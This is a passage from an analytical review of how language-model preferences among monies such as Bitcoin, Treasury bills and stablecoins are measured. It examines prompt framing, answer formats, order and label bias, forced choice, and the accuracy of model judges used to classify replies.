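A model could rank Bitcoin fifth because of what it has learned about the word "Bitcoin" or because of Bitcoin's properties. Wu tried to separate these explanations under the reliable-money frame. Each instrument came with a description covering the eight properties. He used either the instruments' real names or the labels "Instrument 1" to "Instrument 8", and either kept all the descriptions true or swapped Bitcoin's with the Treasury bill's, which made four conditions. In a fifth, he kept Bitcoin's true description but called it "Bitstone", an invented name.

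He found that removing the names moved Bitcoin by at most one place in any model, while giving Bitcoin the Treasury bill's description raised it by up to about two places. Bitstone ranked close to Bitcoin. He concluded that models respond to the bundle of properties and that the name "contributes little".

His per-model figures support a more qualified conclusion. Averaging the nine models' mean ranks in the second of his two runs gives this:

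| What the models saw | Bitcoin | Treasury bill |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, true descriptions | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| No names, true descriptions | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Real names, exchanged descriptions | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| No names, exchanged descriptions | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| "Bitstone", true descriptions | 5.5 | 2.9 |

When name and description agree, removing the name lowers Bitcoin's rank by about half a place. The name matters more when they conflict. An unnamed instrument with the Treasury bill's description has an average rank of 3.2, which falls to 4.5 when the instrument is named "Bitcoin". The difference is much larger in Gemma 3 27B (3.1 without the name, 7.6 with it) and Llama 4 Maverick (2.1 without, 5.4 with). Perhaps a description has less effect on these models when it contradicts what they learned about Bitcoin in training. The Treasury bill shows no such effect, since Bitcoin's description lowers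 its rank by about two places whether or not it is named.

The small effect of removing the names from true descriptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. An anonymous instrument that is decentralised, scarce and less than fifty years old is easy to recognise, so the model may still be ranking it as Bitcoin. Bitstone could be recognised in the same way, and its name also begins with "Bit". The condition with neither names nor true descriptions cannot resolve this, because a model that sees only descriptions has to rank by them.

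The audit also cannot identify which properties affect the models' rankings. The exchange between Bitcoin and the Treasury bill changes six properties at once, so any movement cannot be attributed to one of them. Wu also compared properties across instruments and found that legal-tender status, government backing, liquidity and a long history are associated with better ranks, while decentralisation and scarcity are associated with worse ones. But only cash has legal-tender status in his coding, so the effect of legal tender cannot be separated from that of being cash. Similarly, only Bitcoin and Ethereum are decentralised. Bank deposits and Treasury bills have identical descriptions, which leaves seven distinct descriptions from which to estimate eight effects. Wu acknowledges this and calls his estimates associations with bundles of properties. A better design for separating the effects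 would assign properties to invented instruments independently and at random, so that some were both scarce and government-backed, for example.

His coding also involves judgements. He marked Bitcoin as lacking high liquidity and as carrying counterparty risk, because many people keep it with an exchange. People who hold the keys to their own coins have no such counterparty, which is what Bitcoin's supporters value most. The descriptions may therefore have lowered Bitcoin's ranking somewhat in the name test. But they are a poor explanation for the differences between frames, because the instruments stayed the same.

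### Does the frame reconcile the two results?

Models in Wu's study ranked Bitcoin low as reliable money. Wu argues that this is compatible with the institute's results because the rankings depend on how the prompt is framed, and that neither result shows an unconditional preference. Consistent with this, Bitcoin ranked first under his agent frame, and it also led in the March study, where the models were given an agent role. But the studies differ in several ways that limit how much the frame can explain.

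His list omits stablecoins, so nobody knows whether Bitcoin would still rank first for an autonomous agent if USDC were included. Apart from Ethereum, the other options were instruments that software cannot easily hold. The audit can therefore help explain why models ranked deposits and Treasury bills lower, but not how they chose between Bitcoin and digital dollars.

The models also ranked named options instead of answering freely. In a separate test, Wu had Gemma 3 27B choose between Bitcoin and one competitor at a time, and measured how much more probable the model made one answer than the other. Averaged over seven competitors, its preference for Bitcoin was equivalent to about 52% under the autonomous-agent frame, 76% under the crisis frame and 12% under the reliable-money frame. Yet the same model had placed Bitcoin in the top three in every usable ranking for an autonomous agent. The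 two tests may have used different competitors, but the result suggests that the strength of the agent effect depends on how the model is asked.

His ten repetitions are not independent observations either. At temperature zero they differ mainly in the order of the instruments, so the variation among them measures sensitivity to that order, not how much answers would vary at ordinary temperatures or if the same frame were worded differently. This hardly matters for a difference of five places in the ranking, but it matters a great deal for the gap of 0.37 between "reliable money" and "store of value".

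The paper gives each of the eight frames a short label and leaves the prompts to a replication package, so a reader cannot tell whether the "autonomous economic agent" prompt also mentioned censorship resistance or other criteria from the March study. If it did, the rank of 1.20 reflects both the role and those criteria.

Neither study tested every combination of role and purpose. The institute varied the purpose but always assigned the agent role, while Wu treated the agent role as one frame among eight. The missing experiment would give the same models the institute's scenarios with and without the agent role, and with variants such as an agent that has a bank account. Testing versions of the original prompt, each with one clause removed, would show which clause affects the ranking.

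### Claude Opus 4.7 as reliable money

The audit is inconsistent about how Claude Opus 4.7 ranks Bitcoin as reliable money, which matters here because Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin more often than any other developer's in the March study. Wu writes that Claude Opus 4.7 is "unremarkable" under the reliable-money frame and favours Bitcoin mainly under investment-oriented ones. Yet in his second run of the name test, which asked the same reliable-money question with real names and true descriptions, the model ranked gold first every time and Bitcoin at 2.6, while no other model gave Bitcoin a rank better than 4.2. In the supplementary test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Bitcoin at 6.6 on a question about reliability as money.

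Part of the difference comes from the list of instruments. The supplementary test replaced the index fund and property, which Claude had ranked below Bitcoin, with balances at the payment services PayPal and Alipay. If both ranked above Bitcoin and nothing else changed, Bitcoin would move down two places, from 2.6 to 4.6. The remaining two places need another explanation, such as a difference in the prompts or in the descriptions of the instruments.

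The frame sweep does not clearly support "unremarkable" either. Under the reliable-money frame, Bitcoin reached the top three in 8 of 89 replies and ranked above the Treasury bill in 9. Claude alone would produce about that many if it answered as it had in the name test, but those replies could also have come from other models. A breakdown by model would show which. Until then, it remains possible that Claude Opus 4.7 places Bitcoin anywhere from second or third to seventh on what looks like the same question.

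### A distorted preference or a conditional one

Interpreting these results as distortions of each model's true ranking of monies requires an undistorted frame as the standard. A prompt with no assigned role doesn't provide one, because the model then answers in its default persona, which is also a role. An average over many frames depends on which frames are included. Bitcoin's average rank over Wu's eight frames is 3.6, well above the middle of the ranking, but without the crisis and autonomous-agent frames it is 4.4, almost exactly in the middle.

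Alternatively, a model may have no ranking of monies independent of the prompt's framing, only the conditional tendencies that Wu defines as preferences. On this view, the agent prompt and the reliable-money prompt measured different preferences, and neither is more real than the other. Developers and regulators would then want to know the ranking under the framing in which a system will operate.

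This second interpretation fits Wu's results better, and it can be tested because it implies that rankings should stay the same when only the wording changes. Rankings within the reliable-money frame were fairly stable. The models largely agreed with one another, with a concordance of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bitcoin came fifth in both runs. But both runs used the same wording, so they don't test whether rankings hold when the wording changes.

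Research outside monetary choice suggests that wording alone can have a large effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict, in two versions that it treats as logically equivalent. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of replies to the first version and 68.8% of replies to the second. If the versions are equivalent, no change of purpose can justify the difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investment portfolios were coherent about the economic content, much like textbook rational agents, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when only the label or position changed.

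A role may also prompt a model to act out a familiar script. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a classic experiment in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model nearly always took the sure outcome under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure outcome in 99.4% of replies about gains and 37.5% of replies about losses, the asymmetry the experiment is famous for. The effect was even larger on invented scenarios, so the model was not just recalling the textbook figures. It may have learned what result such experiments are supposed to produce and answered accordingly.

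The role of an "autonomous AI agent in a digital economy" could have the same effect. Much of the writing about such agents comes from people who expect them to use crypto, so a model may choose Bitcoin because the character would. The choice would still be a preference in the operational sense, but it would reflect the character. A researcher could compare the model's choice in the role with its advice to a company about where to keep the funds of an agent the company owns. If the two differ although the agent's needs are identical, the role is probably influencing the choice.

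A limited version of the true-preference interpretation may still hold, in which some models favour Bitcoin more than others under every frame, even if the frame determines how high it ranks. In Wu's supplementary test, the models that ranked Bitcoin higher as a store of value also tended to rank it higher for a ten-year holding, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sets of mean ranks. A persistent difference between models would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, however, because the test covered eleven models with five replies per prompt, and six of those models form three pairs that each share a developer.

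## How the answer format changes the choice

A researcher has to choose the form of the answer as well as the role and the purpose. A model can reply freely, pick one of two options, rank a list or score each option on a scale. The researcher can also skip the reply and read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Wu tested one model, Gemma 3 27B, with four of these procedures. Google publishes the model's weights, so anyone can inspect its probabilities. Gemma seems to favour Bitcoin under one procedure and to place it near the bottom under the others.

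| Format | What Wu counted | Result for Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Written choice between two | Replies that chose Bitcoin over a competitor | 11 of 14 |
| Log-probabilities of two answers | Competitors that Bitcoin outscored | 2 of 7 |
| Ranking of eight | Mean position as reliable money | 6.3 |
| Open advice | Replies with a substantive section on Bitcoin | 0 of 10 |

### What each format measures

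An open reply depends on which options the model mentions and how it compares them. For the advice test, Wu used two prompts in five variants each and cut the replies off at 300 tokens. He counted Bitcoin only if it received a substantive section, so the "0 of 10" result doesn't rule out a passing mention or a section that would have come after the cut. A reply that recommends holding three instruments also can't be counted as a single choice.

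A choice between two options doesn't require the model to recall the options and is easy to count, but it shows only which option the model prefers, not how strongly. It can also contradict a ranking. In Wu's supplementary test, all eleven models chose the Treasury bill over Bitcoin in each of five direct comparisons, including the three that always ranked Bitcoin first as an asset to hold for ten years. Wu describes the direct comparison as one about monetary reliability, so both the question and the format changed, and either change could explain the reversal.

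A ranking of eight instruments contains 28 pairwise comparisons, so each reply yields much more information than a single comparison would. It also forces those comparisons to be consistent, which hides any circular preferences that separate questions would reveal. Gemma ranked Bitcoin 6.3 on average, so Bitcoin beat an average of 1.7 of its seven competitors. That is close to the log-probability result and far from the written choices, although the lists differed. The ranking included an index fund and property, while the log-probability test included the payment services PayPal and Alipay.

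In a rating, the model scores each option separately, for instance from 1 to 7. Ratings allow ties and can show that a model disfavors every option. But a model may give everything a 5 or 6, or agree with most statements. Neither the Bitcoin Policy Institute nor Wu used ratings, so the evidence on ratings comes from questionnaires about personality and politics.

### Written answers and log-probabilities

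For the written choices, Wu gave Gemma seven pairs of instruments, each in both orders, for a total of 14 prompts. Gemma wrote a reply to each prompt, and Wu used a strict rule to identify which instrument it had chosen.

In the log-probability test the model writes nothing. Software attaches each possible answer to the prompt and computes how probable the model finds it. For an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, following a prompt *x*, the score is

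ℓ(*a* | *x*) = Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁).

Bitcoin's margin over a competitor is its own score minus the competitor's. Order-balancing means averaging the margin when Bitcoin is listed first with the margin when it is listed second. Bitcoin wins the pair if this average is above zero. Bitcoin's mean margin was −2.31, so the competitor's name was typically about ten times as probable as "Bitcoin".

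Order-balancing cannot explain why the two tests disagree. Bitcoin won 11 of the 14 replies, so it must have beaten four or five competitors in both orders. If Gemma had always written the more probable of the two names, Bitcoin would have had a positive margin in both orders against those competitors, and therefore a positive average. The log-probability test found a positive average for only two pairs.

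The length of the names might explain it. Each token adds a negative number to the score, so longer names tend to score lower. Per-token normalisation corrects for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens, but it can overcorrect. Suppose Gemma gives the single token "Bitcoin" a probability of 0.6, and gives the tokens "US", "Treasury" and "bill" probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.98. The last two are high because the rest of the name is easy to predict once it has begun. If Gemma writes its most probable answer, it will write "Bitcoin". The summed scores also favour Bitcoin, at −0.51 against −1.28, but the per-token averages favour the Treasury bill, at −0.43 against −0.51.

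This would produce a gap in the direction Wu found, but it is unclear whether it caused the gap he found. He describes his margins as per-token normalised, but they appear to be plain sums, because he reports per-token changes in a separate column and these differ from the changes in the margins. Plain sums give long names lower scores, which should have helped Bitcoin and makes that gap harder to explain.

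The results may also differ because the two tests asked different questions. In Wu's pairwise test of Gemma under different frames, Bitcoin's average margin ranged from −2.78 when the question was about a safe asset to +1.49 when it was about an investment. If the written test was closer to a question about investment, that alone could have reversed several results. Wu acknowledges the gap only in a parenthesis and offers no cause beyond the difference in protocol. Running both procedures on the same prompts and publishing the 14 replies beside the 14 margins would narrow the possible explanations.

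Until someone does that, neither number should be called Gemma's real preference. Log-probabilities show how close a choice was without repeated sampling. Written replies are closer to what a user sees, and they are often all a researcher can get from a commercial model. They also suit models that reason before answering, because the probabilities at the start of a reply may be a poor guide to the choice the model makes after several paragraphs of reasoning.

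### Cancelling the effects of order and labels

The largest controlled study of these effects here is not about money. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so neither of the two had a better claim overall. They then varied five features of the prompt:

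- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

Two settings for each feature give 2⁵ = 32 prompts. With 180 groups of sets, that made 5,760 trials.

In Brucks and Toubia's first experiment, GPT-4 picked the first-listed option in 63% of replies, while an unbiased respondent would pick it half the time. When the labels were letters, it picked B over C in 74% of replies. Using symbols instead of letters as labels weakened the label effect but raised the first option's share from 54% to 73%. Asking for an explanation lowered the first option's share from 68% to 58%. In the worst combination, where B came first and the question asked for the closer set, GPT-4 chose B in 92% of replies. Llama 3.1 reached 99% in its worst case, which used symbols. In a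 second experiment, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels had been randomised made almost no difference.

Those percentages describe how a 2023 version of GPT-4 judged similarity and are not estimates for a current model choosing a currency. The underlying problem still appears, at least in small models. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of them, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the answer options shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the questionnaire item did.

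Brucks and Toubia recommend presenting every combination and pooling the answers, which brought the bias in their data to almost exactly zero. A simple mathematical model shows why this works. Let *d* be the log-odds of choosing Bitcoin over gold on the merits, and let *π* be the pull towards whichever option comes first. The log-odds are *d* + *π* when Bitcoin is first and *d* − *π* when it is second, so their average is *d*.

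With a preference of *d* = 1 and a positional pull of *π* = 2, the model picks Bitcoin 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. Averaging the log-odds recovers *d*, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, but averaging the replies gives only 61%. Balanced counting therefore removes the advantage of position but makes a preference look weaker than it is. The pull also cancels only if it is equally strong whichever instrument comes first.

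If labels matter too, two instruments require four prompts, so that each instrument appears in each position with each label. Three instruments can be listed in six orders and eight in 40,320, so Wu shuffled his lists at random. A systematic alternative for eight instruments is to rotate the list, which takes only eight prompts and puts every instrument in every position once.

A study should report how often a model makes the same choice in both orders, as well as the balanced average. A model that always picks the first option and one that picks at random both average 50%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them. For example, in one condition Wu suppressed an internal signal linked to Bitcoin while Gemma ran. Gemma still chose Bitcoin in 4 of 14 written replies, but never in both orders of the same pair, so the order decided all four.

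Another of Wu's checks cannot detect label bias. He had Gemma choose between anonymous instruments under neutral labels, such as A and B or X and Y, with each description appearing under each label. When both descriptions were identical, the balanced margin was exactly zero, and he takes this as confirmation that no label bias remained. But swapping identical descriptions leaves the prompt unchanged, so the two margins cancel however strongly Gemma favours A.

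### Refusals and forced answers

The March study's instruction not to hedge can make a model choose an option when it would otherwise have answered "it depends." Bitcoin received 79.1% of the savings replies. If half of all savings replies would have been neutral without the instruction, and the other half would have stayed the same, models would have chosen Bitcoin in between 29.1% and 50% of the total without pressure. The institute's data cannot narrow that range or show whether half is a realistic figure.

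The best-known study of this problem, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 14 of which concern the economy. The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had used the test on language models pressed them to pick one of these answers. Without that pressure, five of the ten models gave a valid answer to at most one proposition. The model with the most valid answers, a version of Mistral 7B, still gave none for about a quarter of the propositions.

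Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 63 argued both sides of the proposition, 22 argued one side and only 6 refused outright. A forced-choice study makes the model pick one of four options instead.

Pressure to choose also affected the models differently. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers, even when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added such threats. The older version of Mistral always complied. Pooling the forced answers therefore gives extra weight to the models that complied most often, whose views may differ from those of the others.

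Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way. This pattern suggests that part of the multiple-choice result came from a tendency to agree with statements, or that part of the prose result came from a tendency to reject them. Testing each statement alongside its negation would help detect either tendency. Although the experiment removed the answer options, its prompts still required the models to take a clear stance.

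Developers have since replaced all of these models, but newer models still give neutral replies instead of choosing, as Mahajan and colleagues found in 2026. Such replies also affect any scale of value fitted to the remaining choices. Researchers still use forced-choice questionnaires too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass Test because a fixed format makes large comparisons practical, and it limits its conclusions to positions on that test. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings keep the same direction across questionnaires, which gives some reason to think that forced answers are not arbitrary.

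A researcher could ask each monetary question twice. The first prompt would let the model decline or rate two instruments as equally good, and the second would require it to choose one. A model that chooses Bitcoin both times gives stronger evidence of a preference than one that chooses it only when required to pick.

### Paraphrase and the language of the prompt

The results in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) depend on the answer format. The study gave 400 invented personas to two small open models. When asked to classify each persona's attitude to risk, the Llama model called 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving. When it split $10 between shares and Treasury notes in each persona's place, it put $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women. When it compared a gamble with a series of sure payments, the difference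 between men and women disappeared. The classification question invites a gender stereotype more directly than the gamble does. Wu cites this study and another from 2025 as showing that measured preferences shift with persona and prompt language, but each supports a narrower claim. This one varied the persona but not the language.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the language of the prompts. They gave two OpenAI models the age, sex, education and income of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's choices between lotteries. One item from Hong Kong offered a choice between 800 for certain and an even chance of 50 or 2,000. For respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions from Chinese prompts were further from the real choices than predictions from English ones, although Chinese was closer to the language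 those people used every day. This shows that language affects how well a model imitates people, but it is only indirect evidence about the model's own choices.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, offer a more direct measurement. They told six models to act as a user's assistant and to accept or decline money for waiting an hour before an appointment. By varying the amount, they estimated the price at which each model accepted half the time. The table gives that price in euros for four of the models.

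| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 5.32 |
| User speaks in first person | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 |
| Reasoning before the answer | under 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 3.23 |
| French | 0.37 | 6.14 | 3.95 | 7.40 |
| Dutch | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 10.88 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | over 1,000 | 4.26 | 4.76 |

Retelling the same offer in the first person more than doubled DeepSeek's price and halved GPT-4o's, so no single correction would fix both. Asking in French or Dutch raised the price in all four models. Llama's result in Chinese may not be a price, because in a yes-or-no format, a model that answers "no" to almost everything in Chinese would produce the same figure as one that values an hour at more than €1,000. Reversing the question, so that "yes" means declining the money, would help distinguish the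 two.

Some shifts between languages could be reasonable, because translating a question may change its content as well as its wording. Brucks and Toubia describe earlier research in which changing the price in a prompt also changed the kind of consumer information that a model drew on. A French prompt may likewise suggest a user in France, with French wages and habits.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) separates the effects of phrasing and language more carefully. It had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Models accepted fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and they made their lowest opening offers in Punjabi. The experimenters repeated the game with two paraphrases of the instructions and with a version written in the script of the target language. Using that script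 did not change the overall trends, which suggests that the language of the negotiation caused the differences.

Wu reports monetary rankings only in English, so we don't know how far Bitcoin would move in a Spanish or Turkish prompt. More of the related text in those languages may concern high inflation and saving in dollars. Testing language, paraphrase, order and format one at a time would also miss combinations like the one that pushed GPT-4 to 92%. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, propose listing every prompt a reasonable researcher might have used, running a large set of them, and calculating how much of the variation in the answers comes from each decision. They developed the method for simulated voters, but it would work equally well for the five-year savings question.

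## How replies are classified, weighted and counted

The models in the March study answered in free text, so the institute used a model judge, a language model that sorts other models' replies into categories.

In one reply that the institute has quoted, GPT-5 Mini favoured short-dated US Treasury bills because the American government backs them and they pay a little more than idle cash at a bank. Software sent each reply and a classification prompt to Claude Haiku 4.5, which returned a category, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence summary of the reasoning.

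The category for fiat and bank money covers currency, deposits, bank transfers, payment companies and digital currencies issued by central banks, but not government debt. The prompt places bonds with gold, shares and property under "tokenized real-world assets", on the grounds that software cannot hold a physical asset, so any mention of one must mean a digital token that represents it. The institute has not published the label for this reply. If the judge followed the rule, the reply is one of 99 in that category, all of which the institute counted as "digitally-native" money, and a recommendation to lend to the US government was treated as evidence that models reject traditional money.

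The rule is hard to defend for Treasury bills, because they are already electronic records and a broker could hold them for the agent's owner. But it has little effect on the total. Moving all 99 replies to the traditional side would raise that side's share of classified replies from 9.2% to 10.4%.

### Split portfolios, dollar prices and refusals

When a model divides its money, the judge records only the instrument with the largest share, or the one the model calls its core choice. If a model puts 40% in Bitcoin and 30% in each of the dollar stablecoins USDC and USDT, the study counts one reply for Bitcoin, although 60% of the money is in stablecoins. If every model answered this way, Bitcoin's share of replies would be 100%. Most savings scenarios asked for a single instrument, which should have made split replies rarer, but the institute doesn't report how many it received. Recording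 the percentages and averaging them would avoid the problem.

Replies about pricing are probably harder to classify. An agent might quote its fees in dollars but collect them in USDC, so that fiat is its unit of account and a stablecoin is its means of payment. The prompt has no rule for this case. The institute describes sending the judge the reply but does not mention sending the scenario, which would show whether the question was about the unit of account or the means of payment.

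The last category in the prompt, "other", appears in the results as "unclassified". It combines refusals and ambiguous answers with definite choices that fit nowhere else, such as platform credits, so it doesn't separate models that rejected the question from models that answered it. Survey researchers often keep such cases apart. For example, *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey, with separate categories for people who gave no reason and for unusual reasons.

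### A judge that was also a subject

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the 36 models studied, and 93 of its 252 replies (36.9%) went unclassified. It had the highest rate of any model and almost a third of the study's 304 unclassified replies. The institute explains that Haiku often broke character or refused to engage. That is plausible, but another copy of Haiku assigned the labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replies were unusually evasive or the labelling unusually strict. The unclassified replies also affect a headline result. Haiku named Bitcoin more often than any other instrument, but the institute's count of 22 models that put Bitcoin first matches its own figures only if Haiku is excluded.

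Anthropic made both the judge and twelve of the subjects, although the institute calls its judge independent. Model judges often favour their own work. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also prefer models from their own family, even when they score answers against a fixed rubric.

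Those judges had to decide how good an answer was, whereas Haiku only had to identify what a reply chose, and labeling a reply "Bitcoin" doesn't make the model that wrote it look better. It is easier to imagine a milder bias, in which Haiku more readily finds a clear choice in prose that resembles its own. Repeating the classification with a judge from another developer would be an easy way to check.

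### How accurate model judges are

Some of the best recent evidence on this kind of sorting comes from *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), which gave four models the instructions that human annotators had used to classify messages from economics experiments. One task was to recognise promises. The other two were to infer how many steps ahead a player was thinking, in a voting game and in coordination games. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT 5.4, the strongest model overall, agreed with the human label.

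| Instructions to the judge | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line categories | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One-line categories and worked examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full definitions and context | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full definitions, context and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Full definitions greatly improved agreement when the categories were technical. For promises, a concept the model had already learned, they added almost nothing, while examples added about 15 points. More reasoning by the judge did not compensate for sparse instructions, and in the voting game it lowered agreement by 11.5 points. Once the instructions were complete, formatting and wording made little difference for GPT 5.4. The smaller models did worse, with agreement as low as 68% even with full instructions and examples.

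Identifying which instrument a reply chose is more like recognising a promise than inferring a strategy, and is probably easier than either. The institute's prompt defines every category and lists typical instruments, but it includes no complete replies with their correct labels. On this evidence, adding labelled examples would be the most promising improvement, especially for split portfolios and for prices quoted in dollars but paid in stablecoins.

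These accuracy figures come from favourable conditions. Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages for which two human annotators had agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. They also describe text from economics experiments as a best case, and cite studies in which 8% to 12% of labels changed when researchers reran the same prompt on the same text.

Classification worked less well on the German survey answers. Of the models von der Heyde and colleagues tested, only one given extra training on human-labelled answers performed satisfactorily. The others' accuracy varied across the 22 categories, which changed the overall distribution of answers. This matters for the March study because its main finding is a distribution.

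In the study's results, Haiku labelled none of the 6,804 replies about savings, payments or settlement as computing units, so it was not assigning labels at random. It is more likely to have confused similar categories, such as fiat and stablecoins.

Even a small error rate can distort a small category. Let θ be the true share of replies that choose an instrument, *q*₁ the probability that the judge recognises such a reply, and *q*₀ the probability that it correctly rejects any other reply. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share *p* that the judge will report, and the standard correction:

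*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀), so θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If *q*₀ and *q*₁ were both 95%, correction would lower Bitcoin's 48.3% only to 48.1%, because the mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel. It would lower fiat's 8.9% to 4.4%, and more than half of the replies labelled fiat would be mistakes. Bitcoin's 79.1% for savings would rise to about 82%. Random errors like these would therefore have understated the savings result, though a judge that tended to read ambiguous replies as Bitcoin would have overstated it.

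Comparing developers is riskier because the judge may read some models' replies more accurately than others'. In a test with biology questions, Fiedler found that the same judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the weaker model look better, with apparent statistical confidence. The effect should be smaller here, because noticing that a reply chose Bitcoin is much easier than deciding whether a biology answer is correct. But the 42-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI still rests on the assumption that Haiku read replies from both developers' models about equally well.

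Labelling errors are most likely to change close results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as effects grew larger. Bitcoin's lead in savings is far too large for ordinary labelling errors to reverse, but a few errors could change the count of 22 models that put Bitcoin first. For four of them (Gemini 3 Pro Preview and MiniMax's M1, M2.1 and M2.5), moving five of the 252 replies from Bitcoin to stablecoins would put stablecoins first. Moving five in the other direction would put Bitcoin first for GPT-4.1.

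### What human validation would require

The institute reports no comparison between Haiku's labels and human ones. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, describes such a check. An expert labelled 320 replies, sampled across models and types of task, using the same instructions as the judge. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the earlier labels.

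Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that called every savings reply "Bitcoin" would agree with a perfect human coder about 79% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each coder uses each label. The lazy judge would have a kappa of zero.

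Researchers also need to know how well humans agree with each other. On the hardest distinction in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and only 0.54 between the two experts, so the category itself was difficult. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), which used a different index, GPT-5's agreement with human coders was 0.61, compared with 0.68 among the humans. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that combining several people's labels by majority vote raises a model's apparent agreement with humans, although the majority may have overruled a reasonable minority reading.

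For the March study, a random sample of 320 replies would contain only about three that proposed computing units, so it would be better to read all 489 replies in the three smallest categories and about 140 more from each developer. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, 140 replies are enough to estimate its accuracy for that developer to within five percentage points. These numbers are only a reasonable starting point, since *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the field has no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review.

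The annotators should see the scenario but not the judge's label or the model's name. The institute should also report who the annotators were and how they settled disagreements, both of which *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) records when it reviews studies of this kind. This information is especially important when the annotators might work for an organisation with an interest in Bitcoin. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the human labels to correct the published shares and widening the margins of error to reflect the limited number of labels.

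### How grouping decides the message

Even perfect labels leave open which categories belong together. The Bitcoin Policy Institute reached its 91% for digital money by leaving out the 304 unclassified replies and counting everything except the 809 for fiat:

(9,072 − 304 − 809) / (9,072 − 304) = 7,959 / 8,768 = 90.8%.

Stablecoins account for 3,013 of those 7,959 replies. The Bitcoin Policy Institute disclosed that it had included them, since the press release in its *Future of Money* (2026) mentions dollar-pegged stablecoins in brackets. The next table regroups the same replies and shows them as percentages of all replies for each function.

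| Grouping | Savings | Unit of account | Payments | Settlement | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat alone | 6.0 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Fiat and stablecoins | 12.8 | 45.2 | 58.3 | 52.2 | 42.1 |
| Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies and computing units | 80.6 | 53.7 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 53.4 |

The right grouping depends on the question. A bank that fears losing payments to new networks has reason to group USDC with Bitcoin, because neither needs a bank transfer. A central bank worried about people abandoning its currency would group USDC with the dollar. The institute's heading, "Fiat rejected across all 36 models", seems to address the central bank's concern, but the 90.8% figure is closer to measuring the bank's. With USDC counted alongside the dollar, the models chose money tied to state currencies in most replies about payments and settlement.

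The word "digital" doesn't describe the category well either, because the institute's rules count a central bank's digital currency as fiat and a gold bar as digital.

### How the mix of models decides the winner

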